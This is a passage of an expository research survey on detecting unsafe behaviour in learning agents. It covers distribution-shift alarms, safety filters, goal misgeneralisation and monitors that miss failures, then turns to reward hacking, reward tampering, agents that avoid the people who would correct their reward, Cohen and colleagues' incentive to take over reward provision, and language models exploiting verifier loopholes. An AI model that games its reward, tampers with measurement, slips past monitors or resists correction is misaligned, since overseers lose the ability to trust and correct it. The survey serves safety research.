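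Liu and colleagues prove a similar upper bound for observation errors, but their experiments illustrate its limits by showing that the direction of an error can matter more than its size. With errors of at most 0.05 per reading, the same car had a cost of 184 when the errors were chosen to raise its reward and zero when they were chosen to lower it.

Tomashevskiy also tested a system that treats large shifts as dangerous. It forecasts how far the context will move and compares this with earlier shifts from which the agent recovered. If the forecast is larger, it penalizes risky actions during learning and blocks those whose predicted risk is too high. In a simulation of cars merging onto a highway, traffic density, speed and aggressiveness changed repeatedly, as did the noise in the agent's observations. In the 1,000 steps after a change, violations occurred on 6.9% of steps without the system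 and 4.4% with it.

These figures don't show that the changes caused the violations. Without the system, the rate was almost the same, 7.0%, between 3,000 and 5,000 steps after a change. Conditions had a 50% chance of changing at every step, so the first 1,000 steps after a change contained about 500 more changes. Blocking risky actions might have reduced violations even if something other than the forecast had triggered the blocking, but the experiment didn't test a system like that.

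## Which alarms predict failure

Outside such experiments, the operator of a working robot knows only whether an alarm has sounded, and has to judge whether harm will follow. All four combinations of alarm and outcome occur in practice:

- Alarm and failure. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, gave bowls to a robot arm that had learned to grasp mugs. Enough grasps failed for their monitor to raise an alarm after three attempts.
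- Alarm without failure. The same team flew a simulated drone among four randomly placed obstacles. This differed from its training but was no harder, and two standard detectors still raised alarms in 100% and 98.6% of the tests.
- Failure without an alarm. In the video game CoinRun, a trained agent often jumps over the coin it is supposed to collect. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found that alarms based on the agent's uncertainty rarely sounded when it met the coin.
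- Neither. When the robot arm grasped new mugs similar to those in its training, Farid and colleagues' monitor raised no alarm.

Two rates describe how well an alarm predicts failure. The catch rate is the share of failed runs that triggered an alarm, and the pass rate is the share of successful runs that did not. Most of the studies below count failed tasks, which do not necessarily breach a safety limit.

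### Alarms that respond only to harm

Farid and colleagues wanted a monitor that would ignore harmless changes. Their method gives each trial a score between 0 and 1, where lower is better. For the robot arm, a successful grasp scores 0 and a failed one scores 1. A theorem from learning theory then gives an upper bound on the policy's average score under training conditions. For the mugs, the bound was 0.1, with 99% confidence.

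After n trials in new conditions, the monitor raises an alarm if

average cost − √(ln(1/δ′) / 2n) > bound

where the square root allows for bad luck and δ′ is the accepted risk that this allowance is too small. With δ′ = 0.04, the allowance is 0.40 after ten trials, so the alarm requires at least six failed grasps. After 100 trials the allowance is 0.13, and 23 failures are enough. The chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, which combines the 4% risk with the 1% chance that the bound itself is wrong.

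In the harmless test with four obstacles, this monitor raised an alarm in only 0.1% of cases. The two standard detectors measure the policy network's confidence in its choice, and that confidence can change even when the drone flies just as well.

The team also used a fan to create wind of up to about 5 metres per second around a real drone. Its policy chose each manoeuvre from a depth image, which doesn't show wind, so a score based on the image or the policy's output could not have detected this transition change. The monitor could detect it from the cost, which rose as the drone came closer to obstacles. The monitor's confidence increased with the wind speed and passed the alarm threshold at full wind.

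The drawback is that the robot has to fail, or come close to failing, before the alarm sounds. The alarm can also miss problems when there are few trials. After ten real flights among more tightly packed obstacles, the evidence was still too weak to trigger it. Farid and colleagues suggest using predicted costs instead, so a robot would not have to incur them first.

### Two warning signs together

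*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a system that aims to warn of a failure before it happens. FIPER monitors robot policies trained to imitate human demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning. It raises an alarm only when the observations are unfamiliar and the policy's choice of action is also uncertain.

FIPER uses random network distillation, the novelty score in which one network imitates another, to measure unfamiliarity. It applies the score to the policy's compressed version of the image, because unusual features there are more likely to affect the robot's actions than unusual pixels.

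FIPER measures uncertainty by sampling many action sequences from the policy and estimating their entropy. Variance would be misleading because a robot may have several good options. Suppose half the samples steer a robot to −1, left of a pillar, and half to +1, right of it. The variance is 1, although each option is clear. If the samples instead spread evenly between −1 and +1, the variance falls to 0.33, although many of them lead into the pillar. Entropy, computed over ten equal bins, is correctly lower for the two clear options (0.69) than for the even spread (2.30).

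The system adds up each score over a short window of recent steps. It sets the alarm thresholds by conformal prediction, which ranks scores from successful runs and doesn't assume a particular distribution. One version takes the highest score from each successful run and sets the threshold above, for example, 95% of these maxima. Another sets a separate threshold for each time step, which makes the monitor more sensitive because a run has many chances to exceed one.

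The researchers compared a rule that requires both warning signs with a rule that requires either one:

| Alarm requires | Threshold | Catch rate | Pass rate | Average time of alarm, as a share of the longest allowed run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signs | Separate for each step | 91% | 65% | 30% |
| Both signs | Constant | 59% | 87% | 45% |
| Either sign | Separate for each step | 100% | 5% | 2% |
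| Either sign | Constant | 93% | 43% | 20% |

With a separate threshold for each step, requiring both signs caught 91% of failures with a pass rate of 65%. The "either" rule had a pass rate of only 5% with those thresholds because it flagged almost everything. A fairer comparison is the "either" rule with a constant threshold, which caught 93% of failures with a pass rate of 43%. Requiring both signs is still clearly better, since its pass rate is 22 percentage points higher.

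A monitor that passes 65% of successful runs can still raise many false alarms. If 100 of 1,000 runs fail, the monitor catches 91 of them but also flags 315 of the 900 successes, so only 22% of its alarms precede a failure. The researchers suggest using the "either" rule when a failure could injure someone or break expensive equipment.

FIPER's mathematical guarantee limits false alarms in successful runs under familiar conditions. It does not cover successful runs under changed conditions or the separate thresholds that produced the 91% figure. It also does not cover the share of failures that FIPER catches, because guaranteeing that would require data from failures.

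The benefit of combining the signs also varied between tasks. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the catch rate and the pass rate, where 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Task | Novelty alone | Action uncertainty alone | Both (FIPER) | Best of four earlier methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks (simulated) | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Stacking blocks (simulated) | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
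| Pushing a T-shaped block (simulated) | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Folding a rope (real) | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Pushing a chair (real) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.69 |

In the three simulated tasks, adding novelty to action uncertainty improved accuracy by at most 0.01. Most of the benefit came from the chair task, where the team set the thresholds using only ten successful runs.

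The researchers also sorted the runs by outcome and by whether they had changed the conditions. On average, both scores were higher in failures under familiar conditions than in successes under unfamiliar ones, so they reflect more than unfamiliarity. But a difference in averages doesn't guarantee good alarms. An earlier novelty method, which measures the distance to the nearest cluster of familiar images, also showed a difference, but its pass rate was only 24%.

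The way a monitor adds up its scores also affects what it detects. A total over the whole run tends to be higher for failed runs simply because they last longer, so the alarm comes late. In FIPER's tests, summing over a short window gave earlier warnings. Using only the latest step was slightly faster, but it flagged most successful runs too.

FIPER's results don't show which kind of change is most dangerous. The paper varies starting positions, object sizes and shapes, and how a rope bends, which mixes unfamiliar states with changes in what an action does. It reports results by task, not by type of change.

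### World-model uncertainty as a sign of danger

A safety filter checks each action before the robot carries it out and replaces any that seem dangerous. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) presents one that treats a world model's uncertainty as a possible hazard.

The filter works on the world model's internal state z. A learned function ℓ(z) gives a safety margin, which is negative in a known failure such as a toppled tower. The filter then computes

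V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max_a V(z′)}

where z′ is the predicted next state after action a. V is the lowest margin the robot will reach even if it always takes the safest action. Suppose a fast robot is still 0.4 metres outside a person's safety zone, but even with full braking it will end up 0.1 metres inside. The current margin is 0.4, but V is −0.1. A filter that checks V can intervene before the robot enters the zone.

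This works only if the predictions are accurate. In one of the team's examples, a simulated car drives into a failure region that was missing from the training data. The world model predicts that the car will jump to a safe place, so an ordinary filter allows the action. *Towards Safe World Models* notes more generally that an inaccurate prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable.

Seo and colleagues therefore train an ensemble of models to predict the next internal state. Their uncertainty score u is the entropy of the ensemble's combined prediction minus the average entropy of its members' predictions. If all the models predict the same random outcome, u is zero. If each makes a different confident prediction, u is high. The filter replaces the safety margin with

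min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}

where ε is a threshold and κ is a positive constant. With ε = 0.5, κ = 1 and u = 0.8, the margin is at most −0.3, even if the predicted state looks safe.

Conformal prediction sets ε from recorded runs that the models did not train on. For each run, the method finds a level of uncertainty that only a small share of the run's steps exceed. It then ranks these levels from smallest to largest. With 99 runs and an accepted error rate of 5%, ε is the 95th level. This limits how often the filter flags familiar runs as unfamiliar, but doesn't guarantee that it will detect danger.

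The team first tested the filter on a simulated car that had to stay out of two strips of a square area. The training data contained 1,000 safe runs and none that entered the strips. Because the researchers knew the car's exact dynamics, they could calculate which states were truly unsafe, including those from which the car could no longer avoid the strips:

| Score used in the filter | Safe states recognized | Unsafe states recognized | Balanced accuracy |
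|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the predicted state | 99% | 56% | 0.77 |
| Novelty of the state and action together | 98% | 87% | 0.92 |
| Ensemble disagreement about the transition | 93% | 95% | 0.94 |

An alarm based on the novelty of the predicted state missed 44% of unsafe states because the world model tended to predict familiar-looking states even in unfamiliar situations. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states that the disagreement score flagged to 43%.

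In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to remove the middle block from a stack of three so that the top block landed on the bottom one. The team tried 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Known failures and novelty | 66% | 24% | 10% |
| Known failures and ensemble disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% |
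| Known failures and total ensemble variance | 54% | 18% | 28% |

Ensemble disagreement halved the failure rate compared with no filter. It also replaced about 38% of the arm's actions, while the filter that detected only known failures replaced 7%. Total variance led to slightly fewer failures but far more unfinished runs, because it also flags ordinary randomness as a hazard.

The researchers then tested the filter on a real robot arm playing Jenga, a game in which players remove blocks from a tower without making it collapse. They replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower. The tower fell less often with the uncertainty-aware filter than with the ordinary one.

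These results show that uncertainty about a transition can warn of danger before anything goes wrong. But the filter assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no unknown disturbances or visual distractions appear. The main experiments therefore don't test changes in observations or transitions after training. If a familiar floor became wet, all the models could make the same wrong prediction.

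*When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes a system that uses real observations during operation to estimate its world model's current prediction error and lower safety values that are too optimistic. On a wet floor, such a system could become more cautious, but only after observing an error, such as a first slide.

### Competent agents with the wrong goal

An agent can also fail while acting skilfully in a world whose rules haven't changed. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes this from a capability failure, in which the agent dies, gets stuck or otherwise stops acting sensibly.

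Their formal definition has two conditions. The agent's reward must be low in the new environment, and its behaviour τ must satisfy

p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

on average. Here p_agent is the probability of the behaviour if some goal directs it, averaged over possible goals. The other term, p_device, is its probability under policies that nobody has optimized for a goal. A character that dodges monsters all the way to the right-hand wall is much more likely to be heading for the wall than moving at random.

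The main experiment used CoinRun, in which a character starts on the left of each level and earns ten points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Moving right had always worked in training and was apparently easier to learn than going for the coin.

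Only the starting situation changed. The controls, the images and the reward for touching the coin followed the same rules as before, so a coin in the middle of a level is an unfamiliar state rather than a change in observations, transitions or rewards.

A world model trained on the original levels would probably predict most of the agent's running and jumping well, so its surprise should stay low as the agent passes the coin. Surprise might be largest at the wall, where the model would predict a reward and the end of the level. This is an inference, because no one appears to have published measurements of world-model surprise in this experiment.

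Trinh and colleagues measured other alarms. They tested a CoinRun agent on 1,000 levels and let it ask for help from an expert agent that had trained with coins in random places. In one set of tests, the agent asked for help when it was uncertain about its next action. This improved its results, but the agent asked most often at the right-hand wall, after it had already missed the coin.

They then tried Deep SVDD, a novelty-scoring method that trains a network to map familiar inputs close to a single point and scores new inputs by their distance from it. They applied it to the game's images and to the agent's internal features. These alarms worked better than action uncertainty, but only about as well as asking for help at random moments. With the internal features, they found no link between the alarms and the appearance of the misplaced coin.

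To find out why, they trained helpers directly on levels with misplaced coins, which a real monitor would not have for training. A helper given the game's images requested help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was absent. A helper given only the agent's internal features requested help on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it, because it had learned to do so near ledges, where coins often appeared. The agent's internal features apparently contained no usable information about the coin, so a monitor that relied on them could not react to it.

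Counting rewards doesn't reliably expose the problem either, because an agent can run into a coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than a baseline agent's 55.50%.

Monitoring progress on the task might help. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) uses one monitor to detect erratic behaviour, by checking whether successive action plans are consistent, and another to detect lack of progress, by querying a vision-language model. The CoinRun agent moves consistently, so only the progress monitor could flag it. That monitor would need to be given the task, collecting the coin, because measures of novelty and surprise don't include that information.

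Much of the other work on goal misgeneralisation is about preventing it. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing coins randomly in just 2% of training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent that trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of each level learned to find them anywhere in a level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) changes the training objective to focus on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. In simulated grids, this made agents more robust than ordinary training on varied levels did, though it didn't always find the ideal policy.

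Another option is to inspect the policy before using it. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a readable decision tree. The tree showed that the agent had learned a route for one layout instead of how to reach the goal and avoid lava. In later tests, the agent got stuck when the goal or lava moved. The dissertation calls this goal misgeneralisation, but getting stuck is a capability failure under Langosco and colleagues' distinction.

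Langosco and colleagues argue that a capable agent with the wrong goal may be more dangerous than an incompetent one, because it can use its skills to reach harmful states. Their experiments show agents pursuing the wrong goal but don't demonstrate this greater danger. Missing a coin, for example, is not unsafe.

### Predicted success and real failure

Engineers also use world models to estimate whether a robot policy will succeed. The policy acts inside the model, which generates an image after each action. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven such models detect the conditions in which a policy begins to fail.

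The researchers used a conventional simulator to find 60 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position, orientation or size of an object, but in which a policy's success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points. They then ran the same policy ten times in each scene inside every world model. The world models underestimated the difference in 400 of the 420 comparisons (95.2%).

In one pair, a robot had to adjust a bottle. Turning the bottle by 20 degrees reduced the policy's real success rate in the simulator from 100% to 0%. Four world models predicted that success would increase, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 points. Chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern, because repeating the simulator tests reproduced the changes to within about two points on average.

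A world model can correctly predict that a policy will fail but be wrong about how. In a block-sorting task, one policy failed while grasping the small block in 66% of runs and while placing a block in 16%. One of the world models predicted 6% and 46%. An engineer relying on those predictions might try to fix the wrong part of the policy.

These tests measure forecasts rather than surprise, because each world model continued from its own generated images and never compared them with the real outcome. A monitor that made that comparison might have detected a large prediction error when the robot failed to adjust the bottle. But the error would have appeared during the failure, too late for someone who had used the forecast to decide whether the robot was ready.

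Another approach is to train a monitor on examples of failure. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) does this for robot policies that take camera images and written instructions. A small network reads the policy's internal state at each step and estimates the risk that the run will fail. It learns from runs that people or the simulator labelled as successes or failures.

An earlier method called SAFE works in the same way but uses only runs from familiar conditions. SAFECAST adds runs with distracting objects, cluttered backgrounds or reworded instructions, both to train the network and to set the alarm threshold. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over nine threshold settings:

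| Policy and setting | Always predict failure | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀, simulation | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π₀, real robot | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π₀-FAST, real robot | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE in every case. But for one policy on the real robot, always predicting failure gave a higher F1 score than either method. This strategy scores well on F1 when failures are common, and its score of 0.73 implies that about 58% of the runs failed. The comparison shows that the extra data helped, but it doesn't show that the alarms were good enough to use.

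Rajaprakash and colleagues warn that the monitor may work less well under changes unlike those in its training data. Trinh and colleagues' results suggest another limitation. If a policy's internal state contains no information about an object, a network that reads that state can't use the object to predict failure.

### Does surprise predict danger better than novelty?

It is plausible that transition surprise predicts unsafe behaviour better than observation novelty, because surprise means the agent's actions no longer have the expected effects, whereas an unusual image may be harmless. This argument depends on several premises, some better supported than others.

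Surprise can sometimes reveal dangerous changes that novelty misses. Wind leaves the drone's depth image unchanged but moves the drone off course, so comparing its predicted and actual movement could reveal the wind. In Mittag and colleagues' LunarLander tests, models of transitions also detected altered movement better than novelty scores did, though a novelty score did better on a stuck engine.

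Novelty alarms would also have to be mostly harmless, and the clustering method's pass rate of 24% shows that many are. But the best evidence against novelty concerns novelty used alone. In Römer and colleagues' tests, novelty still provided some information about failure, and adding it to action uncertainty raised accuracy from 0.80 to 0.96 in the chair task.

The available evidence doesn't support the assumption that changes in what actions do are more dangerous than changes in observations. Small observation errors alone pushed Liu and colleagues' simulated car far beyond its safety limit, and there is no equivalent experiment for changes in what actions do. A surprise score might still detect such observation errors, but Liu and colleagues did not measure one.

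The warning also has to come in time. Surprise can only be measured after an outcome, so on a wet floor the first alarm may come after the robot has already slid into a person's path. Seo and colleagues' filter acts earlier, but it uses disagreement between predictions instead of surprise.

Finally, surprise would have to accompany nearly all unsafe behaviour. Goal misgeneralisation is a likely counterexample, because an agent can pursue the wrong goal through predictable movements. Another is a robot with failing brakes whose world model has learned to predict the failure.

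No published study appears to directly compare transition surprise with observation novelty as predictors of safety violations. The closest is Seo and colleagues' car experiment, in which disagreement about transitions had a balanced accuracy of 0.94 and the novelty of the predicted state had 0.77. Novelty reached 0.92 when the score included the action, so most of the improvement came from considering the action together with the state rather than from replacing novelty with disagreement. The researchers had also removed the dangerous region from the training data, so danger and unfamiliarity coincided by design.

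The claim is therefore plausible for some physical changes but unproven in general. A direct test could use Liu and colleagues' car simulation, which already records violations at every step. Researchers would change the observations in some runs and the physics in others, and include some unfamiliar states where the rules stay the same. They would set both alarms to the same false-alarm rate on clean runs, then count the violations for which each alarm went off early enough for the car to stop.

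## What a strange reward can and cannot reveal

Suppose the warehouse robot delivers one parcel and receives a reward of 10, when its world model predicted 1. The gap of 9 is large enough to set off an alarm, but it doesn't reveal the cause, and the right response depends on the cause.

### Four explanations

In this example, the scanner pays for every label it reads, and a dial on its housing sets the number of points per reading. At least four explanations fit the reward of 10:

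- The pay rule changed. A manager turned the dial from 1 to 10 because deliveries to this bay have become more important.
- The scanner failed by accident. A loose contact makes it report each reading ten times.
- The agent found a loophole in a misspecified rule. The robot rocks back and forth in front of the scanner, which reads the same label ten times in one step.
- The agent tampered with the scanner. The robot pushed against the dial and turned it from 1 to 10.

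A turned dial or a loose contact changes the reward rule, so an ordinary delivery now earns 10 points. The loophole leaves the rule unchanged. An ordinary delivery still earns 1 point, and rocking would always have earned 10, but the world model had no data on rocking.

A misspecified reward works as written but gives points for something its designer did not want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines a reward as misspecified if it does not preserve the true objective's ranking of outcomes. The warehouse's designer prefers two delivered parcels to one parcel that the scanner reads ten times, but the rule gives 2 points for the first and 10 for the second. Giving 10 points per reading instead of 1 would not by itself be a misspecification, because multiplying every reward by ten leaves their order unchanged.

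In reward tampering, the agent changes how its reward is measured or delivered, instead of doing the task. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, define two forms:

- Reward function tampering. Designers assume that certain conditions hold, such as the robot leaving the dial alone, and expect the reward function to match their intentions if they do. The agent tampers if it influences the reward function by making one of these conditions fail.
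- Input tampering. The agent changes the relationship between the relevant facts and the information that reaches the reward function, beyond the range the designers intended. The robot would do this if it pushed the scanner round to face a shelf of ten labelled parcels.

Neither definition requires intention, so a robot that knocks the dial by chance also meets the first. The more serious case is a robot that has learned to turn the dial because this increases its reward.

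The line between a loophole and tampering depends on how someone describes the world. If the state includes the position of the dial, turning the dial is an ordinary move to a state with a reward of 10, much like rocking. Everitt and colleagues therefore conclude that nobody can identify reward function tampering in a standard Markov decision process, which describes a problem by its states, actions, transitions and rewards. Someone first has to specify which part of the world is the measuring device. The terms also overlap. The same paper excludes "gaming" a reward function from reward tampering, but later describes input tampering as a kind of gaming. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates exploits of flawed reward signals from exploits of poorly constrained environments, and calls the boundary fuzzy.

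The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) explains that a more accurate reward can in principle stop an agent from gaming the reward, whereas tampering may call for better protection of the software and hardware. The warehouse could deal with the rocking by giving the reward once per parcel, and with the dial by fitting a locked cover.

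### Evidence from outside the reward

An overhead camera, a log of changes to the pay rule and a record of contact with the scanner would separate the four explanations:

| Explanation | Overhead camera | Change log | Contact with the dial |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pay rule changed | One parcel, which passes the scanner once | A manager's change to 10 points | None by the robot |
| The scanner failed | One parcel, which passes once | No change | None |
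| Loophole | One parcel, which passes ten times | No change | None |
| Tampering | One parcel, which passes once | No authorized change | The robot pushed the dial before the reward rose |

The camera is an independent check of the outcome. It can also show whether the robot really delivered ten parcels at once, which would be harmless. This matters because an unexpectedly high reward can come from a good new idea. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* gives the example of move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo, a creative move that a loophole detector should not flag.

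The scanner might have failed at the same moment the robot touched the dial, so the contact doesn't prove that the robot caused the higher reward. Staff could test this by resetting the dial and repeating the delivery with and without the contact.

The same problem occurs in tests of language-model agents, which use software tools to complete tasks. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di et al., 2026) describes two runs of one task that earned the same reward. One agent solved the problem and the other took a prohibited shortcut that was open to both. In another run, an agent tried one forbidden route, abandoned it and earned its reward through a different one. A record that connects an agent's action to the reward is therefore stronger evidence of how the agent earned it than an open route, or even an attempt to use one.

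Their system collects such records from the computers that run the test. It distinguished agents that used a forbidden route from those that merely had access to one with 96% accuracy, compared with 36% for a detector that read only the transcript. When records are missing, it can return "inconclusive". But Zheng and colleagues note that an agent can respect every technical boundary and still exploit a weak test of success. The rocking robot does this without touching the dial. Someone who knows the purpose of the task has to judge whether reading one label ten times should score ten points.

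### The causal path to the reward

Everitt and colleagues represent tampering with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what can affect what. The warehouse has two relevant paths:

- action → parcel's position → reward
- action → dial's position → reward

The designer wants the robot to earn its reward through the first. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its observed reward. Turning the dial meets both conditions.

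A diagram can rule out such a goal but can't establish one. If the dial has a locked cover, so that the diagram has no arrow to it from the robot's action, the robot can't have turned the dial and the reward of 10 must have another cause. If there is an arrow, the robot could tamper with the dial but may never have learned to.

In the paper's main example, an agent moves diamonds and rocks around a grid. Its observed reward is

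θ_diamond · (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock · (rocks in the goal area)

where each θ is +1 or −1. The designer wants θ_diamond = 1 and θ_rock = −1, but the agent can switch either value by stepping on a particular square. The best policy for observed reward sets both to +1 and collects everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, the agent then receives 3 points, while the intended reward is −1. A world model that has learned what the squares do would predict the 3 points exactly, so even tampering need not be surprising.

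One remedy is to have the agent evaluate its plans by its current reward function. Under the current rule of one point per reading, turning the dial adds nothing to a plan's value. But some of these agents would resist legitimate corrections. In a version of the grid where the initial rule wrongly rewards rocks, an agent that takes its own future changes of behaviour into account avoids the user who would correct the rule. An agent that ignores those changes lets the user correct the rule and collects diamonds. Neither design helps if the final rule is misspecified, because both only remove the incentive to change the rule.

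### When the faulty reward is the expected one

A misspecified reward does not necessarily cause prediction errors in a world model, because the model learns from the rewards the agent actually receives. In one boat-racing game, an agent scored highly by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets while losing every race. A world model trained on those scores could accurately predict the reward for each target, even though the designer wanted the boat to finish the race.

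A new exploit may be surprising at first, but repetition during training removes the surprise. Suppose the robot's world model doesn't distinguish rocking from ordinary delivery and predicts the average reward for all deliveries in its training data:

| Share of deliveries with rocking | Predicted reward | Error when rocking earns 10 | Error when an ordinary delivery earns 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 9.0 | 0.0 |
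| 10% | 1.9 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 90% | 9.1 | 0.9 | 8.1 |

Once the rocking exploit makes up more than half of the data, an ordinary delivery is more surprising than rocking. A better model would learn to predict a reward of 10 for rocking and 1 for an ordinary delivery, so neither would cause an alarm.

Exploits can reach this level quickly because training reinforces whatever earns reward. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied this in language models trained on programming problems in environments with known loopholes. They define the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled attempts exploit a loophole (the 50% row in the table). Their data cover 325 training runs with 33 combinations of model, problem order and training settings.

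Some models that rarely exploited a loophole at first reached the onset sooner than models that exploited it more often. The order of the problems, the number of attempts at each one and the learning rate all affected the timing, which also varied between runs with identical settings. A low initial rate is therefore weak evidence that data from later in training will make a clean baseline.

Deng and colleagues built a simulator that learns from a few smaller runs how exploits spread. Its predictions of the median onset in new settings were off by 11.3% on average. It also helped them find an order of problems that let training continue 96.6% longer before the onset. An engineer could use such a forecast to decide when to save a reference model for a monitor, though the study did not test this. As described earlier, a saved reference can keep flagging legitimate changes.

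Exploits can also appear abruptly. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built four environments with misspecified rewards and varied the agents' capabilities, for example by using larger networks or training them longer. More capable agents often earned more of the stated reward and less of the true one. In some cases, behaviour changed sharply at a capability threshold and the true reward dropped. When this happens, the exploit may become normal soon after the first surprising reward.

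### The corrupted-reward model

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, asked whether an agent could learn the true reward from a faulty one. Their model, the corrupt reward Markov decision process, adds a corruption function C to the usual states, actions and transitions:

R_observed(s) = C(s, R_true(s))

In the model, all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a state is corrupt if its observed reward differs from its true reward. The boat's loophole, a broken sensor and a hijacked reward channel all count as corruption, because each produces a gap between the two rewards. The model therefore covers whether a reward is wrong, but not which of the four explanations is correct.

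The paper measures failure by regret, the amount of true reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for its environment. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, then

worst-case regret of any policy ≥ ½ × worst-case regret of the worst policy

The proof pairs each world with a second one in which a state with true reward x has true reward 1 − x instead. The corruption function also changes, so that the observed reward stays the same. The agent receives the same data in both worlds and so behaves identically, but behavior that earns high true reward in one world earns low true reward in the other.

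For the warehouse, divide the rewards by ten, so an ordinary delivery pays 0.1 and rocking pays 1:

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed reward for an ordinary delivery | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Observed reward for rocking | 1 | 1 |
| True reward for an ordinary delivery | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| True reward for rocking | 1 | 0 |
| Regret per delivery if the robot always rocks | 0 | 0.9 |
| Regret per delivery if it never rocks | 0.9 | 0 |
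| Regret per delivery if it rocks half the time | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Without further information, the robot can't reduce its worst-case regret below 0.45, which is half of 0.9. If World A seems absurd to a person, that is only because people know what a warehouse is for.

The difficulty remains even when few states are corrupt, many have high rewards, and the agent can reach every state and stay there. Everitt and colleagues showed that under these conditions, an agent that maximizes observed reward can still lose almost all the available true reward. So can a Bayesian agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence of the true one, because it has no way to learn which states are corrupt. With 100 states of uncertain reliability, the average regret can reach 0.99 per step.

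*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) describes a related problem for an idealized agent that learns its goal from rewards. A reward could mean that people value something in the world, such as a delivered parcel, or that they value the reward itself being sent. No observation can refute the second interpretation, and an agent that adopts it has an incentive to take control of its reward.

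### Information that escapes the result

The impossibility result depends on allowing every kind of corruption. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so it has no other evidence against which to check a high reward observed in a corrupt state. The 2017 paper proposes decoupled feedback, in which the agent can also learn about a state's reward without being in that state, for example from a supervisor's evaluation.

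Suppose at most q states give corrupt reports. The agent can learn a state's true reward if it receives a report about that state from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2q different states. In the second case, correct reports outnumber wrong ones. With q = 1, reports from three different states are enough. If the rocking delivery is worth 1 point in two reports and 10 in the third, its true reward is 1.

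This works best for sensor faults that occur in particular places. If the warehouse sends the same misspecified rule to every reporting point, all three reports will be 10. According to the paper, without a limit on corruption, the agent can't tell a world with no corrupt states from one where all states are corrupt in a consistent way.

Another kind of extra information is an assumption about how rewards vary. Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, assume that the true reward changes smoothly between similar states:

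|R_true(x) − R_true(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

where d is a chosen distance between states x and y. Corrupt states have to break this limit more severely than any others. The method ranks states by how badly they break it, then removes the worst ones until no violations remain.

Mancuso and colleagues tested this on two grids of 25 cells, where the true rewards ranged from 6 to 10 and a few corrupt cells gave a reward of 11 instead of 6. An agent that treated the observed rewards as true earned an average true reward of 48. An agent using the new method earned 64, the same as an agent given the true rewards, but needed about twice as many training episodes.

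In the warehouse, a delivery with a reward of 10 would break the limit if its distance from similar deliveries with a reward of 1 were less than 9. A legitimate bonus for urgent parcels would also break it. A misspecified rule whose rewards vary smoothly would pass the test, so this method detects one pattern of corruption and can't confirm that a reward reflects the designer's intentions.

### When the record contains only the verifier's verdicts

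*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, September 2026) applies a similar argument to language models. Developers often train these models with a verifier, a program that accepts or rejects each answer, for example by running code against tests. An answer can pass the tests and still be wrong. The paper examines whether a monitor could discover such answers from the training record.

Let R(x, y) be 1 if the verifier accepts response y to prompt x, and 0 otherwise. Let c(x, y) be 1 if the response is correct, and 0 otherwise. The verifier never rejects a correct response, so c ≤ R, but it may accept wrong ones. The record L_t contains all prompts, responses and verdicts up to time t, along with the model's parameters and the gradients used to update them. It contains no other information about correctness.

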